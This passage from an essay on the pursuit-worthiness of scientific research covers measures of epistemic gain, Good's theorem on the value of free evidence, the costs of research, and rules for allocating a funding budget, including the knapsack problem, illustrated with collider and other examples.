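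Almost every experiment yields some gain, so a no-lose argument also has to show that every outcome would be important. The OPERA experiment appeared to have detected neutrinos travelling faster than light, until the physicists found that part of the apparatus was badly connected. They learned about a fault in their equipment, but that knowledge wouldn't have justified building the detector. 4 gravitons' *Experiments Should Be Surprising, but Not Too Surprising* (2025), a post on a physics blog, gives the more extreme example of an observatory for checking whether the Sun rises, which would be certain to get a result, but a worthless one.

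People also have to agree on what the outcomes are worth. The Higgs discovery was a triumph for experimentalists, but many theorists would have preferred a result that pointed beyond the Standard Model. Some of the strongest critics of the Superconducting Super Collider, which the United States abandoned in 1993, were solid-state physicists who thought their own research was underfunded. A guarantee that the collider would find something did not answer their objection.

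There is a similar disagreement about the Future Circular Collider, a proposed successor to the Large Hadron Collider. Some critics worry that no clear result is in sight. The philosopher Michela Massimi replies that physics often progresses by excluding possibilities. Fischer agrees only when the excluded possibilities had some plausibility to begin with, which is what a no-lose argument would have to establish. But Fischer thinks it would be a mistake to demand such an argument for every experiment, because researchers could rarely give one for exploratory work with little theory behind it.

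### Measures of epistemic gain

The gains so far have been invented numbers. One way to calculate a gain is to ask how much uncertainty a study would remove. The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a hypothesis with probability p, it is

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p) bits.

Entropy is 1 bit when the hypothesis is as likely to be true as false, and it falls to zero as the probability approaches 0 or 1. The expected gain from a study is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after it.

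Another approach measures how much closer to the truth a study would bring someone's probabilities. A scoring rule is used to grade a probability once the truth is known. Under the squared-error rule, a person who gave the hypothesis probability p has an error of (1 − p)² if it is true and p² if it is false. Calculated with that person's own probability, the expected error is p · (1 − p), and the gain from a study is the expected reduction in this error.

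These two measures can rank studies differently. Suppose one study is a perfect test of a hypothesis with a probability of 0.01, and another is a weak test of a hypothesis with a probability of 0.5. The weak test gives the right answer 62% of the time, so it moves the probability to 0.62 or 0.38.

| Study | Expected reduction in entropy | Expected reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect test, probability 0.01 | 0.081 bits | 0.0099 |
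| 62% reliable test, probability 0.5 | 0.042 bits | 0.0144 |
| Perfect test, probability 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.25 |

The perfect test of the improbable hypothesis has nearly twice the expected gain of the weak test when gain is measured by entropy, but the weak test has almost 50% more when gain is measured by squared error.

Entropy is also the expected error under the logarithmic scoring rule, so both columns measure accuracy. The rules differ in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. A person who gives a true hypothesis a probability of 0.01 has an error of 6.6 bits under the logarithmic rule, compared with 1 bit for a person who gives it 0.5. Under the squared-error rule the errors are 0.98 and 0.25, so the confident mistake is only about four times as bad. Ruling out a small chance of being badly wrong is therefore worth relatively more under the logarithmic rule. Which rule a scientist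 should use depends on how much worse it is to be confidently wrong than to be unsure, and mathematics does not settle that.

A no-lose theorem is also less reassuring under both measures. A perfect test always produces a verdict, but it removes 1 bit of uncertainty for someone who starts by giving a discovery a 50% chance and only 0.08 bits for someone who starts by giving it 1%. So people who disagree about the probability of a discovery will also disagree about the expected gain. Fischer recognises that probability and gain can interact in this way, but thinks the problem is limited because the value of a result also depends on other things, such as how much further research it makes possible.

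Some research improves a theory without changing how probable anyone thinks it is. A physicist may work out how an accepted theory explains a familiar effect, or remove an apparent conflict between two accepted theories. Such work counts under Laudan's measure, which is the number of problems solved, weighted by their importance. But to use this measure, people have to agree on what the problems are. The Standard Model can accommodate the measured mass of the Higgs boson only if its parameters are very finely adjusted. This is not a contradiction, and physicists disagree about whether it needs an explanation. They would therefore also disagree about whether a theory that removed the need for adjustment had solved a major problem or none at all. Counting problems is difficult too, since one astronomer may treat the motions of five planets as one problem and another as five.

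Nyrup himself argues that if two hypotheses are alike in every other respect, scientists should test the one that would explain more, meaning the one that would give us more understanding if it were true. Suppose that treasure hunters can search only one of two caves. The treasure is equally likely to be in either, but one cave could hold twice as much. They should search the larger cave, even though its size is no evidence that the treasure is there. An old objection to treating good explanations as probably true is that the world need not be the way that would satisfy us most. Nyrup avoids this objection because he treats the quality of an explanation as a reason to test it and doesn't assume that better explanations are more likely to be true.

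He illustrates this with a case that the philosopher of physics Allan Franklin studied. In the 1950s physicists were puzzled by a set of particle decays. The masses indicated that the decays came from a single particle, but this conflicted with the principle of parity conservation, under which a process and its mirror image follow the same laws. In 1956 T. D. Lee and C. N. Yang suggested that the weak force might violate the principle, and proposed experiments to test this. Others had mentioned the possibility before and attracted little interest, but experimenters took it up once it offered a solution to the puzzle, although many expected to refute it. Richard Feynman lost a bet, at 50 dollars to 1, that the experiments would not show a violation.

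Someone who considers those odds fair gives the violation a probability of about 2%. For that person, even a perfect test would remove only about 0.14 bits of uncertainty, compared with 1 bit from a coin toss. The experiment was worth more than a coin toss because of what a violation would explain, which entropy does not measure.

Nobody has a scale for measuring understanding, and philosophers disagree about what understanding is. Nyrup needs to assume only that some hypotheses would provide more of it than others. Comparing them still requires care, because a change that makes a hypothesis explain more can also make it less probable. In practice, Duerr and Fischer use theory virtues as indicators of gain. Wolf and Duerr (2024) do the same in *Promising Stabs in the Dark*, a study of rival explanations for the accelerating expansion of the universe.

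### Good's theorem on free evidence

Evidence can also be valuable because it improves a later decision. In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence. He was criticising the view that a probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence. Suppose a gambler knows that a champion jockey will ride a horse called Eclipse, and knows much else about the race. On that view, the probability that Eclipse will win given only the jockey is as correct as the probability given everything the gambler knows. But any sensible gambler would bet using the second probability.

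The statistician I. J. Good replied in 1967 with a three-page note, which *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out step by step. Good proved that when a person can make a free observation before choosing, looking first has at least as high an expected utility as choosing at once. Looking first is strictly better unless the same choice would be best whatever the observation showed.

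For example, suppose an astronomer has one night on a telescope and must choose between two instruments. A camera will yield 10 units if a certain faint object is a brown dwarf and nothing otherwise. A spectrograph will yield 4 units either way. The astronomer gives the object a 30% chance of being a brown dwarf, so the camera yields 3 units on average and the spectrograph is the better choice. There is also an old archive image that correctly indicates 80% of the time whether such an object is a brown dwarf. The table breaks down each instrument's expected yield by what the image might show.

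| Choice | Image suggests a brown dwarf | Image suggests something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 2.40 | 0.60 | 3.00 |
| Spectrograph | 1.52 | 2.48 | 4.00 |
| Look first, then choose | 2.40 | 2.48 | 4.88 |

An astronomer who looks can take the larger entry in each column instead of having to choose one row and accept both of its entries.

The general proof works in the same way. Let g(j, k) be the part of the expected utility of act j that comes from cases in which the observation has result k. Then

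Σₖ maxⱼ g(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(j, k).

The left side is the expected utility of looking and then choosing, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing immediately. The left side cannot be smaller, because a person who looks can still choose the same act whatever the result. The theorem concerns expectations, so free evidence can still do harm in a particular case. For example, there is a 14% chance that the image will wrongly suggest a brown dwarf and lead the astronomer to waste the night with the camera.

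Others had reached similar results before Good. Torsell describes an argument that the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson published in 1931, and the statistician L. J. Savage proved a version in 1954. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, reports that Frank Ramsey had the idea in the 1920s and recorded it in two manuscript pages with a diagram. Ramsey plotted the expected utility of the best available act against the probability of some proposition. The curve is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points lies on or above it. Evidence may raise or lower the probability, but the average of the possible new probabilities, weighted by how likely each is, equals the original one. The average expected utility after the evidence therefore lies on such a line and cannot be below the curve.

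A commenter on *The principle of predicted improvement*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Good's theorem to accuracy by treating the assignment of probabilities as the act and a quadratic score as the utility. A person should therefore expect free evidence to improve that score, or at least not to worsen it. The same holds for the logarithmic score. Each score has a sagging curve like Ramsey's, but the curves differ in where they bend. The curve for squared error bends equally everywhere, while the one for entropy bends most sharply near 0 and 1. The astronomer's curve consists of two straight lines that meet at a probability of 0.4, where the camera becomes the better instrument. An image that was only 55% reliable could not raise the probability from 0.3 to 0.4, so it would be worth nothing for this decision, even though it would slightly reduce the astronomer's uncertainty.

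Good's proof depends on several premises, which Skyrms makes explicit. Gathering evidence must not change the facts or the available choices. Lighting a match to check that it is dry violates this premise, because the match can't be used again. The person must also be certain that they will update correctly on the evidence and then choose the best act. Someone who suspects that they will misread the evidence, or act foolishly on it, may have good reason not to gather it.

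The proof also assumes Savage's decision theory, in which a choice is not evidence about the state of the world. The theorem fails in Richard Jeffrey's theory, which lacks this restriction. Suppose a player can take either a closed box alone or the closed box and $1,000 in plain view. A psychologist who is good at predicting people's choices has put a million dollars in the closed box only if she expected the player to take it alone. On Jeffrey's theory, the player should take the closed box alone, because doing so is evidence that it contains the million. But a player who looked inside first would then take both, whatever was in the box, and taking both is evidence that the box is empty, so the player refuses to look even when looking is free.

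Later work has tested whether the other premises can be relaxed, and how far. Graves (1989) extended the result in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* to evidence that makes a proposition more probable without making it certain, such as a glimpse of something in poor light. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that, under the plausible decision theories for people whose beliefs are too vague for exact probabilities, the result does not extend to them. This matters for research because few scientists could give an exact probability for a new theory.

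The theorem's most important premise for choosing projects is that the evidence is free. Good stated that the result holds "provided that the cost is negligible", and he applied it mainly to evidence that people already have. Consulting one's records is an observation that usually takes little effort, so it is worth using all of them. When evidence has a cost, it is worth gathering only if the expected improvement exceeds that cost. Looking at the archive image improves the astronomer's expected yield by 0.88 units. If finding the image takes up telescope time worth 1 unit, the astronomer should choose the spectrograph without looking. The same comparison applies to studies whose benefits people measure in health or money. For research that has a cost, the theorem guarantees only that the expected benefit before costs is not negative, so it does not show that any particular study is worth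 doing.

### Trivial truths and significance

Epistemic gain is not simply a reduction in uncertainty. Finding out whether the Higgs boson exists is a greater epistemic gain than watching 1,000 fair coin flips, even though it provides at most 1 bit of information and the flips provide 1,000.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher raised the general problem in *The Advancement of Science* (1993), in a passage that Nyrup quotes. Anyone can collect truths about the shapes and colours of nearby objects or the changing temperature of a room, and can produce endless more by joining old ones with "or", but most of these truths are boring. Kitcher replies that science seeks "significant truth", and he counts progress in explanation among its goals.

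The formula can account for this by giving each question a weight for its significance. To find the gain from an outcome, we multiply the reduction in uncertainty about each question by that question's weight, then add up the results. Questions about the coin tosses have a weight near zero, while a question about the Higgs boson has a large one.

Trivial questions with a weight near zero can still outweigh an important one if there are enough of them. If a coin toss has a thousandth of the weight of an important question, then 1,000 tosses are worth as much as settling that question. To avoid this, one has to set the weight of trivia to exactly zero or cap its total value.

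Setting the value of dull facts at zero is also a problem, because they sometimes turn out to be useful. A single temperature reading from one place is dull, but climate science depends on long series of such readings. Fischer reports a related criticism by Vijay and Arrabito that a genome database may show its value only years later, in analyses nobody had in mind when it was built. A defender of Kitcher can answer that such data are significant because of their likely uses. That seems right, but it means that to judge a fact's significance, people have to predict what other researchers will do with it.

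Another objection is that significance depends on whom one asks. According to research that Fischer cites, theorists value supersymmetry research differently from phenomenologists, the physicists who connect theories with experiments. Standards also change over time. In Thomas Kuhn's account of science, a community's shared framework, or paradigm, determines which problems matter. Galileo's telescope observations were not worth making by the standards of Aristotelian physics, but they helped replace those standards with ones by which they were clearly worthwhile. If significance is relative to a community, so is a project's expected gain. Kitcher's later book *Science in a Democratic Society* (2011) considers moral and political goals alongside epistemic ones, which makes the weights a matter for non-scientists too.

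People can also choose weights to fit a conclusion. A physicist who wants a collider can call its questions fundamental, and a critic can call them remote from everything else in science. Nothing in the formula shows which of them is right, and a precise calculation of entropy adds little if the weight that multiplies it is a guess. But many decisions do not require exact weights. In the first detector example, where a null result is worth 5 units and the rival study is worth 30, the detector is the better choice if the discovery is worth more than 130. Two scientists who value the discovery at 150 and 300 units can therefore agree to choose the detector.

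This kind of agreement is easiest to find among people who work on related questions. Fischer thinks that when a physics experiment competes for money with one from a distant field, there may be no meaningful way to compare their epistemic worth.

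## What counts as a cost

Good's theorem is about evidence that costs nothing, but nearly all research uses resources that could have gone to something else. For an experiment, Fischer counts the money needed to set up and run a laboratory, and non-financial costs such as moral hazards and the consequences of a late answer. When judging theories, Duerr and Fischer count only the mental effort of an idealised scientist. A funder comparing real projects has to consider at least six kinds of cost: money, researchers' time, mental effort, equipment, delay, and harm to research subjects.

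### Estimating the costs

Money is the easiest cost to estimate, because suppliers quote prices and similar past projects have spending records. But estimates for unusually large machines can still be far off. The projected cost of the Superconducting Super Collider rose from $3.1 billion in 1986 to $8.3 billion in 1990, before construction began.

Nobody knows in advance how long a study will take, so an estimate of researchers' time should average the possible durations, weighted by their probabilities. If a study has a 70% chance of taking two years and a 30% chance of taking five, its expected duration is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.9 years. A planner who budgets for the most likely duration, two years, underestimates the expected time by almost a third. Salaries are only a rough measure of what this time is worth. If just one person in a laboratory can read the scans, a month of her time is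 worth whatever the other projects lose while they wait for her.

Mental effort has no unit. One can estimate it from how long people with similar training took to solve problems of similar difficulty, but this converts effort into time, so the budget shouldn't then list effort separately. For ideas too new for such comparisons, Duerr and Fischer look for indirect signs of low effort, such as simplicity or strong links to established fields. For example, biologists working on the modern synthesis, which joined Darwin's theory of natural selection to genetics, could draw on what zoologists and palaeontologists already knew.

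The cost of new equipment is its price minus its value to later projects. The cost of using existing equipment is what its other users lose, so a night on a telescope has a cost even if somebody paid for the telescope long ago. Large machines also need people to coordinate them. Fischer cites a comparison by Nick Huggett and Mike Schneider between the Large Hadron Collider and a Penning trap, a device that can hold a single electron while physicists measure its magnetism. The equipment for the trap is about the size of a small car, and one scientist can keep track of all its parts. Nobody can do that for the collider, and ATLAS, just one of its detectors, needs a formal system of technical reviews to manage the risks.

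The cost of delay depends on who is waiting. Suppose a regulator wants another six months of trials for a drug that has an 80% chance of working and, if it works, would help 1,000 new patients a month. On average, waiting deprives 0.8 × 6 × 1,000 = 4,800 patients of a useful treatment. The regulator has to weigh this against the harm of approving a drug that doesn't work.

The philosopher Jamie Shaw argues that research with no expected application has no deadline of this kind, and that scientists who want such discoveries soon are seeking promotion and prestige. Fischer replies that delay can break up a research community. If no machine follows the Large Hadron Collider, young particle physicists will have nothing to train on, and some results may never be obtained. One could estimate this cost from the number of specialists who would leave and how long it would take to train replacements.

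Researchers can calculate the expected harm to subjects, but they can't determine by arithmetic alone whether anyone may trade that harm for knowledge. For example, if a trial has 500 volunteers, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious reaction, the expected number of serious reactions is 0.5.

### Skills, facilities and borrowed methods

The same project can require much more money and time from one group than from another. Suppose a study needs an electron microscope and someone trained to use it. A laboratory that has both can finish in 3 months for $40,000. A laboratory that has neither must first spend $500,000 on a microscope and 9 months on training. Duerr and Fischer point out that scientists can acquire a missing skill with fewer resources if they have good connections to a neighbouring field that already has it.

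If the microscope will serve ten studies, the funder should not charge the whole $540,000 to the second laboratory's first study. The funder can subtract the savings on later studies from the first study's cost or count them among its gains, but should not do both.

Skills can also come from a different subject. Nyrup argues in *Of Water Drops and Atomic Nuclei* (2020) that an analogy can make a project worth pursuing because it lets scientists apply a modelling method they already understand to a new field. The main example is the liquid drop model of the atomic nucleus. An earlier draft, *A Pursuit Worthiness Account of Analogies in Science*, describes this example in detail.

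In 1928–29 George Gamow, then a doctoral student from Russia, proposed a model that treated the nucleus somewhat like a small drop of water, with surface tension holding its particles together. He tried to use it to calculate how strongly different nuclei are bound. His curve had the right general shape but was accurate only for the lighter elements. When he tried to repair the model by including electrons in the nucleus, he ran into a theoretical paradox, and by the summer of 1930 he was turning to other work.

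Other physicists took up the model anyway. After the discovery of the neutron in 1932, Werner Heisenberg and Carl von Weizsäcker revised it to fit the measurements better. Niels Bohr and others used it to explain artificial radioactivity, treating the particles that leave an excited nucleus as if they were evaporating from a drop. In 1938–39 Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch combined the two lines of work to explain nuclear fission.

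Nyrup asks why it was reasonable in 1930 to spend time modelling the nucleus as a water drop instead of working on a mathematical model with no analogy behind it. He answers that adapting an existing method is usually quicker than inventing one. He thinks it also increases the possible gain, because understanding a phenomenon requires understanding the model that explains it, and physicists already understood how to model drops. It isn't clear that they also thought the drop model more probable than the many alternatives, and it didn't promise to unify the physics of water drops with that of nuclei, since the two explanations would be very different.

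A borrowed method may not fit. Suppose that building a model from scratch takes 24 months. Adapting a borrowed one takes 6 months, but there is a 40% chance that it will fail and the researcher will have to start from scratch. Trying the borrowed model first takes an average of 6 + 0.4 × 24 = 15.6 months. It is the quicker plan as long as the chance of failure is below 75%.

The physicist Norman Campbell thought in 1920 that it was never difficult to find a theory that explains some laws, but that requiring the theory to display the right analogy made the search harder. *A Pursuit Worthiness Account of Analogies in Science* answers that scientists with too many hypotheses need good ones more than new ones. That seems right, but the liquid drop model is a single famous success, so it is weak evidence of how often borrowed methods save time.

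### Experience with colliders

The usual example of the value of experience in particle physics is a pair of machines that began operating in 1989, the Stanford Linear Collider (SLC) in California and the Large Electron–Positron Collider (LEP) at CERN. Both collided electrons with their antiparticles, positrons. LEP was a 27-kilometre ring, a larger version of a familiar design. The SLC was the first linear collider, a machine that accelerates particles along a straight line and gives them only one chance to collide. LEP soon had a much higher luminosity, which determines how many collisions a machine produces.

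In a passage that Fischer quotes, Stephen Myers, an engineer who worked on LEP, argues that LEP reached its design luminosity quickly because its builders could learn from earlier machines of the same type. He thinks the SLC was too big a technological leap for a collider that had to produce data on the same timescale. In a talk comparing linear and circular colliders, the physicist Marcel Stanitzki also notes that the SLC was slow to reach its goals and is still the only linear collider built.

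The SLC reused Stanford's existing accelerator, which gave it a head start. If Myers is right, its builders lost more time to inexperience with the new type of machine than they saved by reusing old equipment. But the two colliders also differed in size and budget, and comparing only two machines is not enough to separate these causes.

The Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) was to be built in an 87-kilometre tunnel at Waxahachie, Texas, a site with no existing accelerators. *How did we get there* (Maiani, 2021) recounts that in November 1988 the director of Fermilab, near Chicago, had to tell his staff that their laboratory would not be the site. Construction began in 1991 and stopped in 1993, after the projected cost had risen sharply.

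Myers argues that a complex of accelerators takes decades to develop, and that the SSC would have been a big success if it had been built at Fermilab. He also blames its cancellation on poor planning and disagreement among physicists. Nobody can test the claim about Fermilab, and because several things went wrong at once, the cancellation is weak evidence about any one of them. CERN put the Large Hadron Collider in LEP's old tunnel. This saved the cost of digging a new one, but the smaller ring limited the collider to a lower collision energy than the SSC would have had.

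Myers makes the same argument in favour of the Future Circular Collider. It would occupy a 91-kilometre tunnel at CERN, and Fischer gives its cost as at least $30 billion and its timeline as up to 70 years. Oide and Wenninger (2021), in *FCC-ee*, likewise stress that the design of its first stage, an electron–positron collider, relies on 40 years of experience with circular machines. Blondel reports in *The FCC, half a century on* that the European Strategy for particle physics has recommended this stage as CERN's next flagship.

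Experience with a type of collider doesn't guarantee that a new one will start easily. Stanitzki lists SuperKEKB, in Japan, as an exception to decades of successful circular colliders. If continuity lowers the cost of the new collider, that is a reason to prefer it to an unfamiliar design with the same purpose, but it isn't evidence that what physicists would learn from either is worth $30 billion.

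### Two errors in counting costs

When Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, the United States had already spent about $2 billion on it. Economists call such spending a sunk cost. The money was gone whatever Congress decided, so having spent it was not a reason to continue.

Suppose a laboratory has spent $4 million on an instrument. Finishing it would cost another $3 million and yield 5 units of knowledge, while a new project would also cost $3 million but yield 8. The laboratory should start the new project. A director who finishes the instrument to avoid wasting the $4 million gives up 3 units of knowledge.

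Counting sunk costs can also make people stop too soon. Suppose finishing the instrument would cost only $1 million, and the new project would yield the same 5 units for $3 million. Finishing is now the better choice, but a director who adds the $4 million already spent will put the instrument's cost at $5 million and abandon it. Past spending matters only for what it produced, such as a half-built instrument that lowers the remaining cost, or evidence about whether the project will work.

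The other error is to count an opportunity cost twice. Suppose that a team has one free year, in which it can complete either project A, worth 10 units, or project B, worth 8. The opportunity cost of A is the 8 units from B, and subtracting it leaves 2, the amount by which A is better than B. If the team then compares this 2 with the 8 units from B, it counts B's value against A twice, and B wrongly looks four times as good. The team should either compare the full values of the two projects, 10 and 8, or check whether A's net value of 2 is above zero.

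This mistake is easy to make when following Duerr and Fischer, who list opportunity costs among the costs of an idea and also tell evaluators to compare each project's balance of gain and cost with its rival's. Adding up all the alternatives would also be wrong, because the team could not complete them all in the same year. If the team could instead spend the year on a project C worth 5 units, adding this to B's 8 would give A an opportunity cost of 13 and make the best project look like a loss.

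### Obligations and prohibitions

Some philosophers doubt that weighing gains against costs is the right way to judge research. In *Sins of Inquiry*, DiMarco and Khalifa (2021) start from how people criticise research. They treat research as a practice with norms for asking and answering questions, and hold that criticism arises when someone breaks a norm.

These norms take two forms. An obligation requires some of the scientists able to pursue a question with a certain feature to do so. During a pandemic, for example, some of the people who can develop a vaccine should develop one. A prohibition forbids all scientists from pursuing a question with a certain defect, such as one whose investigation would make animals suffer unnecessarily. Both are *pro tanto*, meaning that a more important norm can override them. Nyrup, by contrast, defends a consequentialist account, on which a project's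 worth depends on the consequences it would have.

One can test whether a prohibition is just a large cost by raising the gain and seeing whether the verdict changes. Suppose an experiment would infect people without their consent, and a funder sets the cost of doing so at 1,000 units. The funder will reject the experiment if it is worth 200 units but accept it if it is worth 1,100. Setting a higher cost only raises the gain at which the funder accepts the experiment. Anyone who thinks that no amount of knowledge could justify the experiment is treating the prohibition as a limit, and removes the experiment from the list before comparing the gains and costs of the remaining projects.

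An infinite cost would not work as a substitute for a limit, because any chance of incurring it has an infinite expected cost. A trial with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing a volunteer would then be as unacceptable as one that was certain to kill one. A limit can be more precise, requiring that volunteers consent and that their risk stay below a certain level.

Other prohibitions are more like costs. Suffering is unnecessary if researchers could get the same answer without it, and even a small cost for suffering would then be a reason to choose the gentler experiment. Fischer raises the harder case of a vaccine that scientists can develop only by harming laboratory animals. Somebody then has to decide whether the vaccine is important enough to justify the harm.

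Philip Kitcher's best-known example is hard to classify as a cost or a limit. According to *The Ethics of Inquiry and Engagement*, Kitcher argues that in many modern societies some research is likely to encourage injustice against disadvantaged groups, and that scientists must refrain from it whatever results they expect. He means research on the natural capacities of members of these groups. The duty looks like a limit because no expected finding removes it, but it rests on a prediction of social harm, and a person who thought the harm unlikely would have little reason to accept the duty.

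Duerr and Fischer object that obligations and prohibitions are seldom enough to decide which project to choose. Most projects have drawbacks and rivals, so the choice depends on whether the gains outweigh the drawbacks. They acknowledge that DiMarco and Khalifa discuss weighing criticisms, but argue that categorical norms like these can only override one another. Several projects may also satisfy all the norms, which leaves the choice among them open. Finally, they think the emphasis on capability is misplaced, because capability matters only as one of the things that lower cost.

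Norms can do some things that a sum of gains and costs cannot. With a norm, a critic can show that an experiment is wrong without ranking it against every alternative, and an ethics committee may have to reject a proposal that has no rival. Norms can also restrict which gains count. A country might allow painful experiments on animals to develop a vaccine but not to satisfy curiosity, however many curious questions the experiments would answer. In a simple sum, enough small gains outweigh any finite cost. Duerr and Fischer also do not supply the weights that they find missing, since they leave the weighing to the evaluator's judgement.

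This answer does not help a funder choose between two harmless studies that differ only in price, even though the cheaper one is clearly better. Duerr and Fischer also have the stronger case on capability. If nobody yet has the skill a question requires, an obligation on people with that skill applies to no one, but paying someone to acquire it may still be worthwhile.

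## Rules for comparing projects that differ in cost and gain

If two projects cost the same, a funder should choose the one with the higher expected epistemic gain, and if their expected gains are the same, the cheaper one. Duerr and Fischer state both rules. Together, the rules imply that a project with a higher expected gain and a lower cost dominates its rival, so a funder who can carry out only one of the two should not choose the rival. Suppose one project would yield 12 units for a cost of 4, and another 10 units for a cost of 5. An imaginary project yielding 12 units for a cost of 5 would be better than the second project, because it yields more for the same cost. The first project is better still, because it yields the same 12 units for less.

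People can apply these rules if they know which gain is larger and which cost is smaller. They don't need to know by how much, or to compare a gain with a cost. But the more ambitious project usually costs more, and then none of the three rules applies. Suppose for now that gain and cost have the same unit. Project A has an expected gain of 10 and costs 5, while project B has an expected gain of 30 and costs 20.

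| | A | B | Change from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Cost | 5 | 20 | 15 |
| Gain minus cost | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Gain divided by cost | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.33 |

Fischer defines the pursuit-worthiness PW of a research project R as a difference:

PW(R) = EEG(R) − C(R),

where C(R) is the cost. By this measure B is better, at 10 to 5. If the better balance means the higher ratio of gain to cost, A is better, at 2 to 1.5. One can also look at the extra gain per extra unit of cost. Choosing B over A adds 20 units of gain for 15 units of cost, or about 1.33 per unit. Whether that is enough depends on the exchange rate, which is the least gain the decision-maker demands for one more unit of cost.

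If λ is the exchange rate, the net value of a project is EEG − λ·C, which is 10 − 5λ for A and 30 − 20λ for B. B is better when λ is below 4/3. Fischer's formula is the special case in which λ is 1, so it favors B. A funder who demands two units of gain for each unit of cost gets a net value of 0 for A and −10 for B, and so prefers A.

Ranking by ratio doesn't depend on the units, so a funder can divide discoveries by dollars without deciding what a discovery is worth. But the ratio ignores size, so a tiny project that yields 0.2 for a cost of 0.1 ranks equal to A. The ratio also depends on whether savings are counted as lower cost or higher gain. If B would leave behind equipment that saves later projects 5 units, the funder could subtract the 5 from B's cost, which makes B's ratio 30/15 = 2, the same as A's. The funder could instead add the 5 to B's gain, which makes the ratio 35/20 = 1.75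 and ranks A higher. B's gain minus its cost is 15 under both methods.

### Spending a fixed budget

A funder with a budget of 20 and many projects like A can carry out four of them and gain 40, more than the 30 from B. Comparing projects by their ratio of gain to cost gives the right choice here because the funder can spend the whole budget on projects like A.

If there is only one A and nothing else to fund, B is the better purchase, because A would yield 10 and leave 15 units of money unspent. If the funder can spend those 15 units on something else, B is still better as long as they would yield less than 20 there, or 1.33 per unit. This is the same threshold as before, because the exchange rate is what the money would yield elsewhere. An exchange rate set this way already includes the opportunity cost, so the funder shouldn't subtract it again.

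Ranking projects by gain minus cost can go wrong under a fixed budget. In *Science Policy*, an essay written in 1985 for a British government advisory board, Metcalfe and Georghiou (2026) recommend ranking research programmes by net present value, which is the value today of the future benefits minus the costs. The funder then works down the list until the money runs out. With many As and one B, the funder would start with B, which uses up the budget for a net value of 10, whereas four As would yield 20. The ranking is reliable when all the projects cost about the same. With an unlimited budget, no ranking is needed, and Metcalfe and Georghiou recommend funding every project with a positive net value.

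Ranking by ratio always gives the best result if projects are divisible, meaning that paying any fraction of a project's cost yields the same fraction of its gain. The appendix to *Robust knapsack ordering for a partially-informed newsvendor with budget constraint* (2023) gives the method and a proof. Like Peirce's rule of equal marginal returns, the method works because moving money to a project with a higher ratio increases the total gain. The best plan is therefore to fund projects in order of ratio, highest first, and spend whatever remains on the last one. With one A, one B and a budget of 20, the funder would pay for all of A and three-quarters of B, for a total gain of 10 + 22.5 = 32.5.

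A survey of 1,000 patients can shrink to 750 and keep most of its value, but many projects, such as telescopes, are all-or-nothing.

### The knapsack problem

Mathematicians call the choice among all-or-nothing projects the knapsack problem, after a traveller who wants to pack the most valuable things without exceeding a weight limit. Let gᵢ be the expected gain from project i and cᵢ its cost, and let xᵢ be 1 if the funder carries it out and 0 if not. With a budget C, the problem is to make

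Σ gᵢxᵢ as large as possible, with Σ cᵢxᵢ ≤ C.

The funder in the example from Šešelja and colleagues faced a small problem of this kind, and did best by backing a cheaper theory together with a slightly less attractive one.

Ranking by ratio can fail when the funder can also choose from two projects that cost 10 each: D, which yields 17, and E, which yields 16. Each project can be funded only once. The four projects, in order of ratio, are A (2), D (1.7), E (1.6) and B (1.5). The table compares a funder who works down this list, skipping any project they can no longer afford, with one who finds the best set.

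| Budget | Working down the list | Best set |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | A, gain 10 | A, gain 10 |
| 10 | A, gain 10 | D, gain 17 |
| 15 | A and D, gain 27 | A and D, gain 27 |
| 20 | A and D, gain 27 | D and E, gain 33 |
| 25 | A, D and E, gain 43 | A, D and E, gain 43 |
| 30 | A, D and E, gain 43 | B and D, gain 47 |

Project A has the best ratio of gain to cost of the four, but it belongs in the best set only at every second budget, so no fixed ranking is right for all budgets. A funding agency that ranks proposals before it knows its budget, and then funds those above a cutoff, may get a worse set than it could have afforded.

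Choosing projects by their ratio of gain to cost can forfeit most of the possible gain. If one project yields 2 for a cost of 1 and another yields 100 for a cost of 100, a funder with 100 units who starts with the better ratio ends up with 2. To limit this loss, the funder can work down the list until a project doesn't fit the remaining budget, then fund either the resulting set or the single most valuable project, whichever yields more. If every project would fit the budget on its own, this always achieves at least half of the greatest possible gain. The loss from working down the list alone is always smaller than the gain from the first project that didn't fit. An agency that awards hundreds of small grants therefore loses little by ranking them by ratio, while one that chooses among three large telescopes could lose most of the possible gain.

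Checking every combination of projects to find the best set soon becomes impractical, because each extra project doubles the number of combinations. A computer can avoid this by considering the projects one at a time. For each possible budget, it compares the best gain from the earlier projects alone with the gain from funding the new project and spending the remaining money on the best set of earlier ones. With 400 proposals and a budget divided into 1,000 steps, this takes about 400,000 comparisons, which a computer can do almost instantly. Estimating the gains is the hard part for a research funder.

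Liesiö (2008), in *Portfolio Decision Analysis for Robust Project Selection and Resource Allocation*, points out that ranking by ratio is also not enough when projects use several scarce resources, or when they substitute for or complement one another, like the studies Peirce discussed. If money is plentiful but a telescope has only ten free nights, and A and B each need all ten, B is better because it yields 3 units per night and A yields 1. Projects that a funder can stop midway also need a different calculation, because the funder doesn't commit the whole cost at the start.

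Health economists face the same problem when they divide a budget among treatments. *Revisiting the decision rule of cost-effectiveness analysis under certainty and uncertainty* (2003) argues that health programmes are not completely divisible, because a patient cannot be divided, and recommends searching for the best set of whole programmes. This is correct, but one patient is a tiny part of most programmes, so the usual ranking should seldom give a result far from the best set. The argument matters more in research, where the smallest useful purchase may be a whole machine.

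### Projects that exclude one another

Sometimes a funder can carry out only one of two projects, even if there is money for both, because they are rival designs for the same site or need the same person. The choice then depends on the extra gain per extra unit of cost. The table assumes an open budget, so the funder will pay for anything that meets the exchange rate.

| Exchange rate λ | If both projects are possible | If only one is possible |
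|---|---|---|
| Below 1.33 | A and B | B |
| 1.33 to 1.5 | A and B | A |
| 1.5 to 2 | A | A |
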